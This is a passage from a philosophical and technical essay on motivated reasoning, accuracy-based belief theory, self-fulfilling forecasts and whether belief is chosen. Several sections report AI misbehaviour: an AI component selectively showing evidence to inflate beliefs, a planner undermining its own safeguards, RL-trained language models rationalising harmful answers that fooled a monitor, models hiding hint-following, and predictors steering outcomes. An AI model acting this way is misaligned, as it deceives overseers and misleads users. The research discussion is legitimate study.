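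Sometimes even two decisions about the same activity need different rewards. A young bird learning to sing should find a good song more rewarding than a bad one, or it will not improve. It should also find practice more rewarding when it sings badly, because that is when it most needs to practise. No single signal does both, so according to Byrnes, the brain evolved to send one signal to the part that controls the song and another to the part that decides whether to practise.

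### How much protection a belief system needs

Demski worried that an agent might not want to keep a protected layer. An agent free to redesign itself could remove anything that did not serve its main goal, and so lose the structure that had let it pursue goals effectively.

Byrnes replies that people happily use tools that don't share their goals, such as pocket calculators. He would enjoy using the chess program AlphaZero even though it isn't designed to promote world peace. If he could edit his own brain, he would leave his senses alone, because he wants to know what is really there. If an agent understands why accurate beliefs are useful, its main goal gives it a good reason to leave the layer in place.

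This reply applies when the agent already understands the arrangement and the belief system is not itself a powerful agent. An agent in training may not yet understand the arrangement. Byrnes uses the name "Fraught Valley" for the period when the planning part of an AI system is clever enough to undermine the other parts but does not yet endorse how they work. He hopes designers can shorten or eliminate this period, but expects the attempt to be messy.

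Demski suggested another safeguard, which is that the belief system can know what the acting part is doing. The reasoner in the checking example has credence 0.6 in a claim and can run checks that are right 80% of the time. Suppose an acting part is trying to make the claim look true. It secretly runs two checks, shows the belief system one verdict of "true" if either check gives one, and otherwise shows nothing. A belief system that took this for a single honest check would raise its credence to 0.857 if it saw the verdict and stay at 0.6 if it saw nothing. Its credence would average 0.785, above the 0.6 it started with.

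A belief system that accounted for the trick would raise its credence only to 0.80 on seeing the verdict. On seeing nothing, it would lower its credence to 0.086, because that means both checks came back "false". Its average credence would be 0.6. The acting part still selects the evidence to show, but it can no longer predictably raise the credence. Demski noted that this works only if the acting part cannot tamper with the hardware or the inputs.

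Metareasoning also answers the worry about important and trivial questions, because the goal determines which computations an agent runs but not what they conclude. The goal can therefore direct the agent's attention and limit how much it computes, and the agent's beliefs need protection only from changes that bypass its rule for updating them.

### Motivated reasoning in people

In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, people's wishes influence what they conclude. Ziva Kunda argued in an influential 1990 review that they still try to be reasonable, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a plausible case for it.

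In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, so greater knowledge of coffee among heavy drinkers is unlikely to explain the result. The women may still have had relevant evidence that the men lacked, since a woman who has drunk coffee for years and feels well has some reason to doubt the article.

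Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) asked people to use a paper strip to test their saliva for a made-up enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed colour. Some participants believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those facing bad news took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it.

Stopping sooner after good news does not bias a reasoner that conditionalises, as in the checking example, although it looks like a clear case of motivated reasoning. To find out whether wishes distort belief, researchers have to measure how people update.

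In experiments published in 2022, Markus Möbius and colleagues gave participants an IQ test and asked how likely they thought it was that they had scored in the top half. Participants then received a series of signals, each correct 75% of the time, and revised their estimates. A Bayesian who began at 0.5 would move to 0.75 after one good signal or 0.25 after one bad one. The participants generally moved too little in both directions, and they gave more weight to good signals than to bad ones. Someone who moved from 0.5 to 0.65 after a good signal and to 0.42 after a bad one, for instance, would average 0.535 and so would tend to grow more confident for no reason. Both biases were much weaker when participants judged a robot's performance instead of their own.

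Alexander Coutts (2019) did not confirm the difference. He compared questions about people's abilities, questions with money at stake and neutral questions, and found similar departures from Bayesian updating in all of them. He warned against attributing them to people's wishes. The evidence from people therefore moderately supports the idea of a partly protected layer. Even in experiments that found a bias, people revised their beliefs in the direction of the evidence, and nobody simply adopted the most pleasant belief.

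### Rationalisation in language models

Researchers can control what a language model learns from, which they cannot do with people. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, to reason in writing before it answers. They used reinforcement learning in five settings. One rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and the other four rewarded it for recommending the risky option, the safe option, the immediate payoff or the delayed payoff.

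In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt and was trained to favour the highest-scoring one over the lowest. The researchers then gave the trained model written principles that required the opposite behaviour. For example, a model trained to recommend immediate payoffs had to follow principles that favoured waiting.

As training went on, the models followed the principles less. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated their reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rating also rose. One model justified a racist essay on the grounds that it would benefit society by making people angry and so raising awareness of racism. A small monitoring model sometimes approved answers when shown such reasoning, though it had correctly rejected the same answers without it.

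The ratings seem fairly reliable. One of the researchers rated 50 examples by hand and matched the judge's score exactly in 27 cases and to within one point in 46, though all the examples came from a single round of one setting. In four of the five settings, the instructions asked the model for its preferred answer before it went through the principles, which invites it to justify that answer afterwards. When Howe and Carroll removed that request, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

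Ned's story suggests an explanation. The same weights produce the model's reasoning and its answer, so training that rewards an answer can also change how the model interprets the principles. But reward may not be essential. Howe and Carroll mention work by Chua and colleagues in which models trained to imitate harmful examples, without reinforcement learning, also came to play down dangerous actions in their reasoning. Perhaps any training that determines the answer will produce reasoning to match. It is also unclear whether the distorted text reflects anything like a distorted belief, since a model could write a bad justification while still representing the facts correctly.

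Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked inside models for evidence on this. Without using reinforcement learning, they gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted its reasoning as motivated. After leaving out cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, they trained probes, which are small programs that predict a label from a model's internal activity.

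A probe given only the activity before the first word of reasoning could predict whether the model would switch. It did about as well as GPT-5 nano, another language model, did after reading all of the reasoning. A probe given the activity at the end of the reasoning did better. In two of the three models, a probe at that point could also identify the hinted answer more than 86% of the time, although the reasoning never mentioned it.

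So at least some of what determines the conclusion is present before the written reasoning begins. The early probe might partly be detecting how uncertain the model is, since an uncertain model is presumably easier to sway. Following a hint can be reasonable, because an expert's opinion is evidence that deserves some weight, but it is wrong to present other reasons as if they had led to the answer.

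The hints had less influence on algebra problems, where the models often kept their original answers, than on common-sense questions. This resembles Kunda's account of people, since it is harder to make a plausible case for a wrong calculation than for a doubtful opinion.

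## Beliefs that change what they are about

Wishful thinking usually makes people less accurate, because wanting something to be true rarely makes it true. But confidence that something will happen sometimes helps make it happen, and then a belief that goes beyond the evidence can turn out to be accurate. The searcher and the calculator agreed about the coin only because the probability p of the claim did not depend on the credence x. They can disagree when p depends on x.

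The philosopher Hilary Greaves described several cases in which a belief changes what it is about in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Konek and Levinstein work through three of them in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*.

### Leap, Promotion and Imps

In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, so that if he has credence x that he will make it, his chance of making it is x. Whatever he believes therefore fits the evidence, and a calculator that starts at 0.6 has no reason to move. A searcher compares the expected penalties, which are

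x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

The expected inaccuracy is 0.24 at a credence of 0.6 and zero only at credences of 0 and 1. The searcher would therefore make itself certain of either landing safely or falling, since both beliefs would be equally accurate.

In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and she can't fake this convincingly. If her credence in being promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. The expected penalty is (1 − x)³ + x³, which is lowest at x = 0.5. That is also the only credence that equals the chance it produces, so both methods give 0.5. But the calculator may have trouble reaching it. If it starts at 0.8, it calculates a chance of 0.2 and moves to 0.2, which makes the chance 0.8, so it keeps alternating between the two. To reach 0.5, it has to move only part of the way toward the calculated chance each time or solve x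 = 1 − x directly.

In Imps, Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − x/2. If she believes her eyes, each has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do is to have credence 0.5 about each of them, for an expected penalty of 0.25 ten times over, or 2.5. If she can persuade herself that there is nobody on the grass, all ten will certainly come out and she can be certain that they will. She is then completely wrong about one child, for a penalty of 1, and right about the rest. For credences in between, as long as her other credences match the chances, the expected penalty is

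(1 − x)² + 10 · (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

which rises all the way from 1 to 2.5. Greaves called this an epistemic bribe. The searcher takes it, and the calculator, which goes by the evidence, does not. Konek and Levinstein note that this particular bribe pays only on some measures of accuracy, but that one can design a bribe that pays on any given measure.

### Naive, evidential and causal versions

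Epistemic decision theory treats credences as options and accuracy as their utility. Its versions differ in how they handle propositions that depend on the reasoner's credence in them. The naive version follows Savage's theory of practical choice and scores every option by the reasoner's present probabilities, which works only if the options do not affect those probabilities. Konek and Levinstein give the example of someone deciding whether to turn on the oven. Leaving it off saves gas whether she is going to eat well or go hungry, so if she forgets that the oven affects which of these happens, she will leave it off every night.

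Under the naive version, a reasoner should keep whatever credence they start with, because x = p has the best expected score on a strictly proper measure when p stays fixed. Emily keeps her belief that the child is there, which seems right. But if Alice starts with a credence of 0.8, she keeps that too, even though she knows that someone with that credence has only a 20% chance of promotion.

The evidential version uses the probability of each outcome given that the reasoner adopts a credence, while the causal version uses the probability the outcome would have if she were to adopt it. The two probabilities are the same in all three of Greaves's cases, so both versions favour certainty for Bob, 0.5 for Alice and the bribe for Emily.

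The evidential and causal versions differ when a credence is a symptom of something and not a cause of it. Suppose a harmless gene makes its carriers confident that they carry it, so that among people with credence x in having the gene, a share x have it. On the evidential version, this case is just like Bob's leap, and the best credences are 0 and 1. On the causal version, the best credence is p, the prior probability of having the gene, because believing you have a gene doesn't give it to you. The causal version does better here, but it doesn't help with Emily, because her credence does cause the children to come out.

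### Trading one belief for others

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to justifying one belief by its effects on other beliefs. He adapts an example from Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist can get a research grant only from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and he is too bad a liar to fool its review board. With the grant, he would discover many important truths and correct many of his errors. Believing in God would therefore make his beliefs more accurate overall, but most people would deny that this belief was justified.

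Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons by allowing harm to one person for the sake of others. Berker thinks accuracy-based theories similarly ignore the separateness of propositions, and he considers this the worse mistake. He says that everyone accepts some trade-offs between people, but that whether a belief is justified never depends on how it affects one's other beliefs.

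One could avoid the scientist's case by counting only a belief's own accuracy, not the accuracy it later causes, or by counting only present beliefs. Berker finds both restrictions arbitrary and thinks the second fits badly with deliberation. Someone who starts to think about a hard question wants to be right when she has finished, not when she begins.

He also argues that trade-offs remain even with these restrictions. Suppose three equally plausible claims form a paradox, and a friend who knows the solution tells you that exactly one of them is false. You try to work out which, get frustrated, and go back to believing all three. You immediately have two true beliefs and one false one. If a true belief is as good as a false one is bad, this is better than suspending judgement on all three.

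This last case is less of a problem for a theory of credences. Certainty in all three claims has a penalty of 1, whereas a credence of 2/3 in each has a penalty of 2 × (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.667, whichever claim is false. So the more accurate credences are also the ones the evidence supports. Cases like Emily's and the scientist's, where adopting a bad belief brings some further benefit, do remain a problem for the theory.

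### Accuracy without coherence

The search for accuracy can favour credences that break the laws of probability, although accuracy arguments were supposed to support those laws. In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie lists this among the surprising consequences of the view that rational credences are those that best promote accuracy. He had described such cases in a 2013 paper.

Konek and Levinstein discuss a similar case, in which Alice has a harsher boss. He is sure to promote her if her credence in promotion is below 0.5, and sure not to otherwise. If she has credence 0.5 in promotion and 0.5 in no promotion, she is not promoted, and her penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Every other pair that sums to 1 has a higher penalty. But she can halve the penalty by keeping 0.5 in promotion and raising her credence in no promotion to 1. This pair sums to 1.5, and no other pair of credences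 has a lower penalty.

Joyce's theorem seemed to rule this out, but it compares different credences in the same world, so it gives Alice no reason to change her credences if doing so changes which world she is in. The theorem shows that for any pair of credences that doesn't sum to 1, some pair that does has a lower penalty in every world. Here the nearest pair that sums to 1 is 0.25 and 0.75. If Alice still missed her promotion, moving there would lower her penalty from 0.25 to 0.125. But a credence of 0.25 gets her promoted, and her penalty is then 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125.

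Caie does not think these cases clearly refute the view. Consequentialism in ethics also conflicts with common judgements, and he finds it a delicate question whether such conflicts show that the theory is wrong or that the judgements are.

Caie's main worry is about reasoners who can't conceive of all the ways their options might affect what they value. For them, the expected accuracy of adopting a credence may be undefined. He argues that in a great many such cases the view implies that every credence is permissible, or that none is, or that one cannot assess them at all. This problem is specific to choosing one's credences by their results. A small child can have good grounds for thinking it is raining without being able to consider what her own credences might cause. To apply conditionalisation, she would need opinions about the weather but not about the effects of her opinions.

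### Judging states instead of acts

Konek and Levinstein accept that taking the bribe would make Emily more accurate, but deny that this makes taking it epistemically rational. They distinguish a credal state from the act of adopting it, using an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both the list and the detective's record say butter but the man bought margarine, his mistake is in the shopping, and it would be absurd to correct the list. The detective's mistake is in the record. Acts are good to the extent that they make the world fit what one wants, while beliefs are good to the extent that they fit the world. Demski's "directionality" refers to much the same contrast.

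The distinction makes a difference to the calculation. To evaluate the act of adopting a credence y, one lets the chance depend on y, as the searcher did. To evaluate the state, one keeps the chance at the value produced by the reasoner's actual credence x and asks which y would fit it best. For Bob, the expected penalty of a state y is

x(1 − y)² + (1 − x)y²

which is lowest at y = x, so he never has reason to prefer another state to his own. For Alice with her original boss, the best state is y = 1 − x, so she is satisfied with her own state only at 0.5. On Konek and Levinstein's account, a reasoner is epistemically irrational if she prefers another state to her own, or ought to given her evidence.

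| Case | Best credence to adopt, for accuracy alone | Credences that are rational as states |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 0 or 1 | any |
| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Promotion with the harsher boss | 0.5, with 1 in the negation | none |
| Imps (the child in view) | 0 | 1 |

Once Emily has taken the bribe, she knows that all eleven children are outside. She can see that being certain of all eleven would be perfectly accurate, whereas her own beliefs have a penalty of 1. But if she tried to adopt that certainty, each child in the summerhouse would again have an even chance of coming out, and she would become less accurate. Konek and Levinstein say that this counts against the act of changing her beliefs, not against the state of being certain.

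They add that acts of adopting credences are not special. A person who cared only about accuracy might also have reason to build the Large Hadron Collider or to read her sister's diary. Leaving the diary alone is not epistemically irrational, even if it means knowing less.

On this account, Emily turns down the bribe even though she knows that this will leave her less accurate. Konek and Levinstein can still recommend the rules of rational belief as means to accuracy, but only to accuracy that comes from fitting one's credences to the world. They compare this with buying a birthday present. You could make sure that your partner gets what she wants by buying her socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks, but a good strategy for buying presents is to find out what she already wants. The restriction is sensible, but it makes rational belief depend on how one becomes accurate as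 well as on how accurate one is.

They also can't guide Bob, who is rational whatever he believes, and they admit that with the harsher boss every credence Alice could have is irrational. If her credence is below 0.5, she ought to prefer certainty that she will be promoted, and otherwise she ought to prefer certainty that she won't. Konek and Levinstein respond that "the problem is with the world", and that practical life contains similar traps. Someone might have to choose between two buttons that read her preferences and are set up so that she can never prefer the one that pays more.

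After taking the bribe, Emily gives no credence to there being a child in front of her, so by her own credences she expects to be perfectly accurate. Strict propriety therefore works in her favour. To criticise her, Konek and Levinstein need an additional principle, that when her credences conflict with the chances she knows about, she should use the chances to estimate accuracy. They defend this principle but grant that it isn't fully general, because one could also bribe a reasoner to form false beliefs about the chances.

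### Counting all of Emily's beliefs

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, deny that the bribe makes Emily more accurate. Greaves scored her on eleven claims, one for each child. But her credences in those claims commit her to credences in all their combinations. One combination is that the child on the grass and the first child from the summerhouse are either both outside or both not. If Emily takes the bribe, this becomes certain to be true, while her credence in it falls from 0.5 to 0.

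With eleven children, there are 2,048 complete descriptions of who is outside. After taking the bribe, Emily is certain of one false description and gives no credence to the true one, so her penalty over all the descriptions is 2. If she refuses, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 descriptions that include the child on the grass. One of these is true, and her penalty is

(1023/1024)² + 1023 × (1/1024)² = 0.999

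The bribe therefore slightly more than doubles her inaccuracy. Joyce and Weatherson prove that the comparison gives the same result when she is scored on every claim she could build from the original eleven. Adding more children to the summerhouse would not tempt her either, because the penalty for refusing stays below 1.

They have an independent reason for counting this way. Ankita forecasts that one short storm will come this week, with a 75% chance of arriving on Wednesday and a 25% chance of arriving on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain all week. The storm comes on Thursday. Scoring each day separately gives Ankita a penalty of 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 and Bojan a penalty of 1, although she was right that there would be a storm and he was wrong. Scoring three possibilities instead (a storm on Wednesday, a storm on Thursday and no storm) still gives Ankita 1.125 but gives Bojan 2.

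Joyce and Weatherson also think Berker's principle proves too much. Suppose Bojan has credence 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. Changing both to 0.5 would make him more accurate overall, but it would make one credence less accurate. If it is never acceptable to make one belief worse to improve the whole, he has no reason to change, and the accuracy argument for probabilism fails. Berker could perhaps reply that Bojan should change because his evidence does not support both credences, and that accuracy is irrelevant.

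Their answer to Greaves covers less than it seems to. It compares only the two extremes, whereas Greaves let Emily adopt any credence. If her credence in the child on the grass is x and her other credences match the chances, her expected penalty over the 2,048 descriptions is

1 − (4x − 2x² − 1)s, where s = [(1 − x/2)² + (x/2)²]¹⁰

At x = 1 this is 0.999 and at x = 0 it is 2, as before, but at x = 0.4 it is 0.994. So even on Joyce and Weatherson's way of counting, a searcher using the Brier penalty would come to doubt that there is a child in front of it, though it would gain almost nothing by doing so.

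Joyce and Weatherson say that their result applies only to bribes that require certainty in a specific falsehood, and they give an example it does not cover. Ankita knows that one claim has a 0.9 chance of being true and another has a 0.5 chance. If she raises her credence in the first to 0.91, the second will become certain. Measured over the four combinations of the two claims, this lowers her expected penalty from 0.59 to 0.18. They suggest that accepting such a bribe may be impossible, and that it is less clearly wrong than accepting Emily's.

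Joyce and Weatherson also narrow what they are defending. Their rule is to have the credences that best track the truth now, and they have no interest in defending beliefs that pay off later. This is one of the restrictions Berker called arbitrary. Konek and Levinstein can motivate something like it by saying that beliefs are supposed to fit the world. But Joyce and Weatherson themselves doubt that "consequentialism" is a good name for a rule that ignores a belief's consequences.

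### Forecasts that people read

Machine predictors face the same problem without any mind-reading children. Suppose that a program publishes a probability x that a certain kind of bank will fail within the year. Worried depositors read it and withdraw their money, so that the chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8x. The only forecast that equals the chance it produces is 0.5. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The expected penalty is

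0.1 + 0.6x − 0.6x²

which is 0.1 at both 0 and 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 0.5. A program that searched for the most accurate forecast would therefore publish 0 or 1. Neither would be honest, since the actual chances would be 0.1 and 0.9. The one honest forecast is also the one with the worst expected score.

Whether a trained program behaves like this depends on where its training data come from. Suppose engineers train it on records from before anyone published forecasts, when 10% of such banks failed. The program's forecasts can't change those outcomes, so training doesn't reward forecasts for being self-fulfilling, and the program learns to forecast 0.1.

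Once the engineers publish the forecasts, the correct answers depend on the forecasts themselves. A forecast of 0.1 raises a bank's chance of failure to 0.18. If the engineers retrain the program on the new outcomes, its forecast rises to 0.18, which raises the chance of failure to 0.244. After ten rounds, the forecast is about 0.46 and still rising towards 0.5. Banks now fail almost five times as often as in the old records, although each round of training only fitted the forecasts to observed outcomes. Something similar could happen with language models, since people publish text the models have written and developers train later models on it.

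Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues gave a general theory of such situations in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a predictor performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it brings about, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected penalty after accounting for its influence on those outcomes. In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal. They proved that retraining leads to a stable predictor if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions and the penalty has a suitable shape. The bank's chance of failure moves by 0.08 for every 0.1 change in the forecast, so each round of retraining closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5. Alice's chance of promotion moved by as much as her credence did, in the opposite direction, so the calculator went back and forth without settling.

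Konek and Levinstein draw a very similar distinction. They call the stable states rational and set aside the optimal acts as merely practical.

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues examined the question for advanced AI in a 2022 post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. They showed that when it can, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point, even if one exists. In a related 2023 paper, the same group showed that for yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence is limited, one can design a scoring rule whose best forecast is as close to a fixed point as one likes. They also proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers.

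A 2023 post, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, changes how the predictor learns instead of how it is scored. It applies a stop-gradient to the chance of each outcome, so training treats that chance as constant. Suppose the predictor gives a bank a 0.4 chance of failure, which makes the true chance 0.42. The slope of the expected penalty is then 2(0.4 − 0.42) = −0.04, so training raises the forecast towards 0.5. If training also accounted for the forecast's influence on depositors, the slope would be 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the forecast would fall towards 0.

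As with the traffic forecasts, ordinary training has the same effect without a stop-gradient, but reinforcement learning can reward a forecast for influencing the outcome. Publishing several programs' forecasts and keeping the program with the best record can do this too, because a forecast then gets credit for an outcome it helped to cause.

A forecast can reach a fixed point and still do harm. Suppose depositors panic only when the forecast is 0.3 or higher, so the chance of failure is 0.05 below that level and 0.95 at or above it. Both 0.05 and 0.95 are fixed points, with the same expected penalty of 0.0475. Retraining leads to 0.05 if the program starts below 0.3 and to 0.95 otherwise. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast under which the bank probably survives. Participants in the 2024 discussion were happy to use a goal to break ties of this kind.

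An older proposal, by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke (2017), is to score a predictor only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. This removes the incentive to influence people, but the predictor then learns what happens when nobody reads its forecast. It would forecast a chance of 0.1 for the original banks, but if anybody read that forecast, the chance would be 0.18.

Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers predictors that advise someone on what would follow from each of several options. A predictor that aims for accuracy has an incentive to steer the person towards the option with the most predictable results, much as Carr's biologist had a reason to burn down the ecosystem. Hudson proposes making predictors compete by giving each one its own score minus its rival's. If both know the same things, a more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither gains by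 steering. Each predictor can still pursue its own score, but the remedy presumably fails if the predictors have some reason to cooperate.

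## Whether drawing a conclusion is a choice

Emily could accept the bribe only if she stopped believing that a child she can see is there. Epistemic decision theory treats credences as options, so it assumes she could do this. Many philosophers think the nature of belief rules this out. Another argument, which applies to machines as much as to people, is that a reasoner that had to choose every part of its reasoning would face an infinite regress and never reach a conclusion.

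### Deciding to believe

Doxastic voluntarism is the claim that people can believe things at will. Nearly everyone accepts that people can do so indirectly. If you want to believe that the lights in your office are on, you can switch them on. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to go to mass and let belief follow. The dispute is about whether anyone can believe something simply by deciding to. William Alston thought this was psychologically impossible. *Mental agency and rational subjectivity* (Campbell and Greenberg, 2023) repeats his example that even half a billion dollars could not get you to believe, by an act of will, that the United States is still a British colony.

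Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* that the concept of belief rules out believing at will, because a belief purports to represent reality. People can't blush at will either, but it is easy to imagine someone who could. A seminar handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), identifies two arguments in his text. First, someone who set out to acquire a state whether or not it was true could hardly think of that state as a belief. Second, once she had acquired it, she would have to take the claim to be true while knowing that she had come to accept it regardless of its truth. Williams thought this impossible, so she could never recognise any of her beliefs as willed. She could then never know that she had the ability, although Williams assumed that anyone who had it would know.

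The handout questions whether someone who can never recognise a belief as willed must also be unaware that she can will beliefs. People know they can forget things, though nobody can identify a particular thing that she has forgotten and still cannot remember. The handout adds that the comparison may fail because forgetting is not an action. Jonathan Bennett challenges Williams with an imaginary community, Credam, whose people can will themselves to believe something if they already have some evidence for it. They then forget having done so. If someone later proves to a Credamite that he willed a belief, he either rejects the proof or loses the belief. Credamites know that they sometimes will beliefs, but never know this of any belief they still hold.

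Bennett thought Williams's conclusion was right but admitted that he could not find a better argument for it. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, tries to supply one. She accepts that the Credamites defeat the original argument and begins with what makes an action voluntary. A voluntary action need not be done in a single step, since preparing dinner is voluntary and takes many. So the number of steps cannot explain why the person who switches on the office lights is not believing at will.

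Hieronymi argues that a reason for believing something can bear on two different questions. Suppose you are wondering whether the butler is guilty. His desire for revenge bears on that question, while a threat to kill you unless you believe he is guilty bears on whether the belief would be good to have. If you find reasons of the first kind convincing, you thereby believe that he is guilty, and there is nothing left to decide, but if you find the threat convincing, you believe only that it would be good to believe him guilty. To believe at will, you would have to believe for reasons like the threat. But you are answerable for what you believe, in that others can ask you what shows it to be true, and "it would save my life" does not answer that question.

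Hieronymi does think that people exercise agency over their beliefs, either by making up their minds about a question or by manipulating themselves, as with the office lights. She also argues that intentions are no more voluntary than beliefs, so believing and acting differ less than they seem to.

Hieronymi's distinction can apply to the searcher, though she writes about full belief, not credence. The searcher adopts a credence because doing so would bring a low expected penalty, which is a reason about the belief and not about the coin. This causes no problem with the coin, because the credence with the lowest expected penalty is also the one the evidence supports. In Emily's case the two differ, and the bribe gives her no reason to think that the grass is empty. So Hieronymi's argument counts against a search over credences exactly when the search and a fixed procedure would give different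 answers.

This argument, like Williams's, is about what counts as a belief. An engineer could build a program that finds the most profitable credence, stores it, deletes the record of the search and then acts on the stored number. The program would be much like a Credamite. Hieronymi might deny that the number was a belief, but it would still govern what the program did.

Some philosophers defend voluntarism, the view that people can choose what to believe. Carl Ginet imagines someone fifty miles from home who wonders whether he locked the front door and, wanting to enjoy himself, decides to believe that he did. Campbell and Greenberg doubt that people can do this. They add that such decisions would explain few of the beliefs people are responsible for, since we also criticise people for ignoring the obvious. Steup goes further than Ginet and argues that people who weigh reasons for and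 against a claim often believe it because they have decided to. In his sense, a juror who concludes from the evidence that the defendant is guilty has made a decision. Campbell and Greenberg reply that the juror is just judging in response to evidence, which nobody denies that people do. The juror's judgment is not a search, because the juror compares the arguments for guilt and innocence, not the results of believing in each.

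### Preparing for a thought and having it

When you multiply 17 by 24 in your head, you can set yourself the problem and bring your attention back when it wanders. But you don't choose the answer, 408, and you probably didn't choose to notice that twenty seventeens are 340. Galen Strawson argued in 2003 that most thinking is like this. Seli (2017), in *Strawson’s Case for Mental Passivity*, describes Strawson's view as limiting mental action to acts of will and "catalysis", which means preparing the mind to receive thoughts. Jenkins (2021), in *The activity of reasoning*, quotes Strawson as saying that what remains after that is "waiting, seeing if anything happens".

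Hilary Kornblith similarly holds that people do not decide to make the judgements they reach by reasoning. In a 2012 book he called epistemic agency, the idea that people are active in forming their beliefs, a bit of mythology. In *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright* (2019), Kornblith argues against the common view that people take charge of their beliefs when they stop to reflect on them. Some of his evidence comes from experiments on "choice blindness", in which researchers ask people whether they prefer strawberry or grape jam, then ask some of those who chose strawberry why they chose grape. Very few notice, and the others explain the choice they never made as fluently and sincerely as people explaining a real one. Kornblith concludes that people cannot directly observe how they reached a decision or belief, and instead work out how they must have reached it.

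The experiments should make us distrust anyone who claims to feel herself choosing what to believe. Seli reports that Strawson's case rests partly on what thinking is like for the thinker, and the experiments cast doubt on that evidence too. If people can't observe how they reach their conclusions, the feeling that a thought simply arrived is weak evidence that it did.

Strawson's better argument is that thinkers do not intentionally control the results of their thinking. This still allows some choice of inference steps. A student can choose to cross-multiply without choosing the answer, much as a metalevel decision process selects a computation and a fixed procedure determines the result. Strawson could ask how the student thought of cross-multiplying. She may have compared it with another method, but she did not choose which methods occurred to her. A search program likewise needs some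 procedure to generate options before it can score them.

Jenkins agrees that people do not decide what to conclude, but denies that this makes reasoning passive. When you look for your keys and find them in a drawer, the search is something you do, although you have no say in where the keys are. A marathon runner does not decide on every movement, and a pianist playing a fast, well-practised phrase need not decide to play an A with her ring finger. Jenkins thinks reasoning is an action in the same way, because the reasoner pursues her own aim throughout, such as finding out whether a claim is true. Digestion, by contrast, may have an aim in some sense, but that aim isn't the person's own.

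A sceptic could reply that reasoning gets its aim from whatever started it, as when someone raises a question and lets her mind work. Jenkins answers that someone may raise one question and end up reasoning about another, so the act that started her thinking cannot determine what she is now trying to find out. This seems right, though the sceptic could look for something passive that keeps thought on its subject. Jenkins considers one candidate, a disposition to return to the question after a distraction, and rejects it because a person can reason about a question without having that disposition.

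A person can be active without searching. The pianist is active throughout the phrase, but she runs through a routine without comparing alternatives, whereas someone looking for keys probably does compare places to look. So even if Jenkins is right, a reasoner could be an agent in the full sense while following a fixed procedure, and the account doesn't require her to compare possible conclusions.

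Kearl, in *Epistemic Control Without Voluntarism*, thinks that the sceptics have been looking for the wrong sort of control. In one example, Tia draws 99 of the 100 balls in an urn and sees that all 99 are black. She believes that if the first 99 are black, the last one is too, so she becomes confident that it is. Ham also draws 99 black balls, but then somebody hits him on the head with a hammer, at just the angle needed to make him confident that the last ball is black. They are equally confident, but only Tia has made an inference. Her conditional belief led her to the conclusion, and with a different conditional belief she would have reached a different one.

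Kearl compares this with the way an intention controls an action. If someone had intended to raise their left arm instead of their right, their left arm would have gone up. People need not choose their intentions to be controlled by them, and they need not choose their conditional beliefs either. Kearl describes conditional beliefs as plans for thinking, which respond to evidence and can guide reasoning without conscious effort. He therefore criticises Jenkins's focus on conscious reasoning, noting that a gifted young mathematician may infer in a moment what takes other people hours of deliberate thought.

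The calculator in the coin example has something very like this control. Before the toss, its credence that the coin was biased, given heads, was 0.615. That conditional credence determined its credence after the toss, and a different one would have led to a different result. Kearl might want more from an epistemic agent than a few lines of arithmetic can provide, but the reasoner he describes carries out a plan rather than picking the best of several conclusions.

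Campbell and Greenberg see a general problem with using agency to explain why people are responsible for their beliefs. If agency means choice, people have too little of it to explain much. If it only means responding to reasons, that responsiveness already explains the responsibility, and calling it agency adds nothing. They don't claim that this refutes every such account, but they suggest that many mental states are neither active nor passive and still belong to a person's own view of the world. This seems to describe most conclusions well. Among the philosophers discussed here, only Ginet holds that people select a belief for what it brings them, and only when both answers are live possibilities and something practical is at stake.

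### Achilles and the Tortoise

One could accept all this as a fact about people and still hope to build a reasoner that chose or approved every step it took. A short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows why it would get stuck. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

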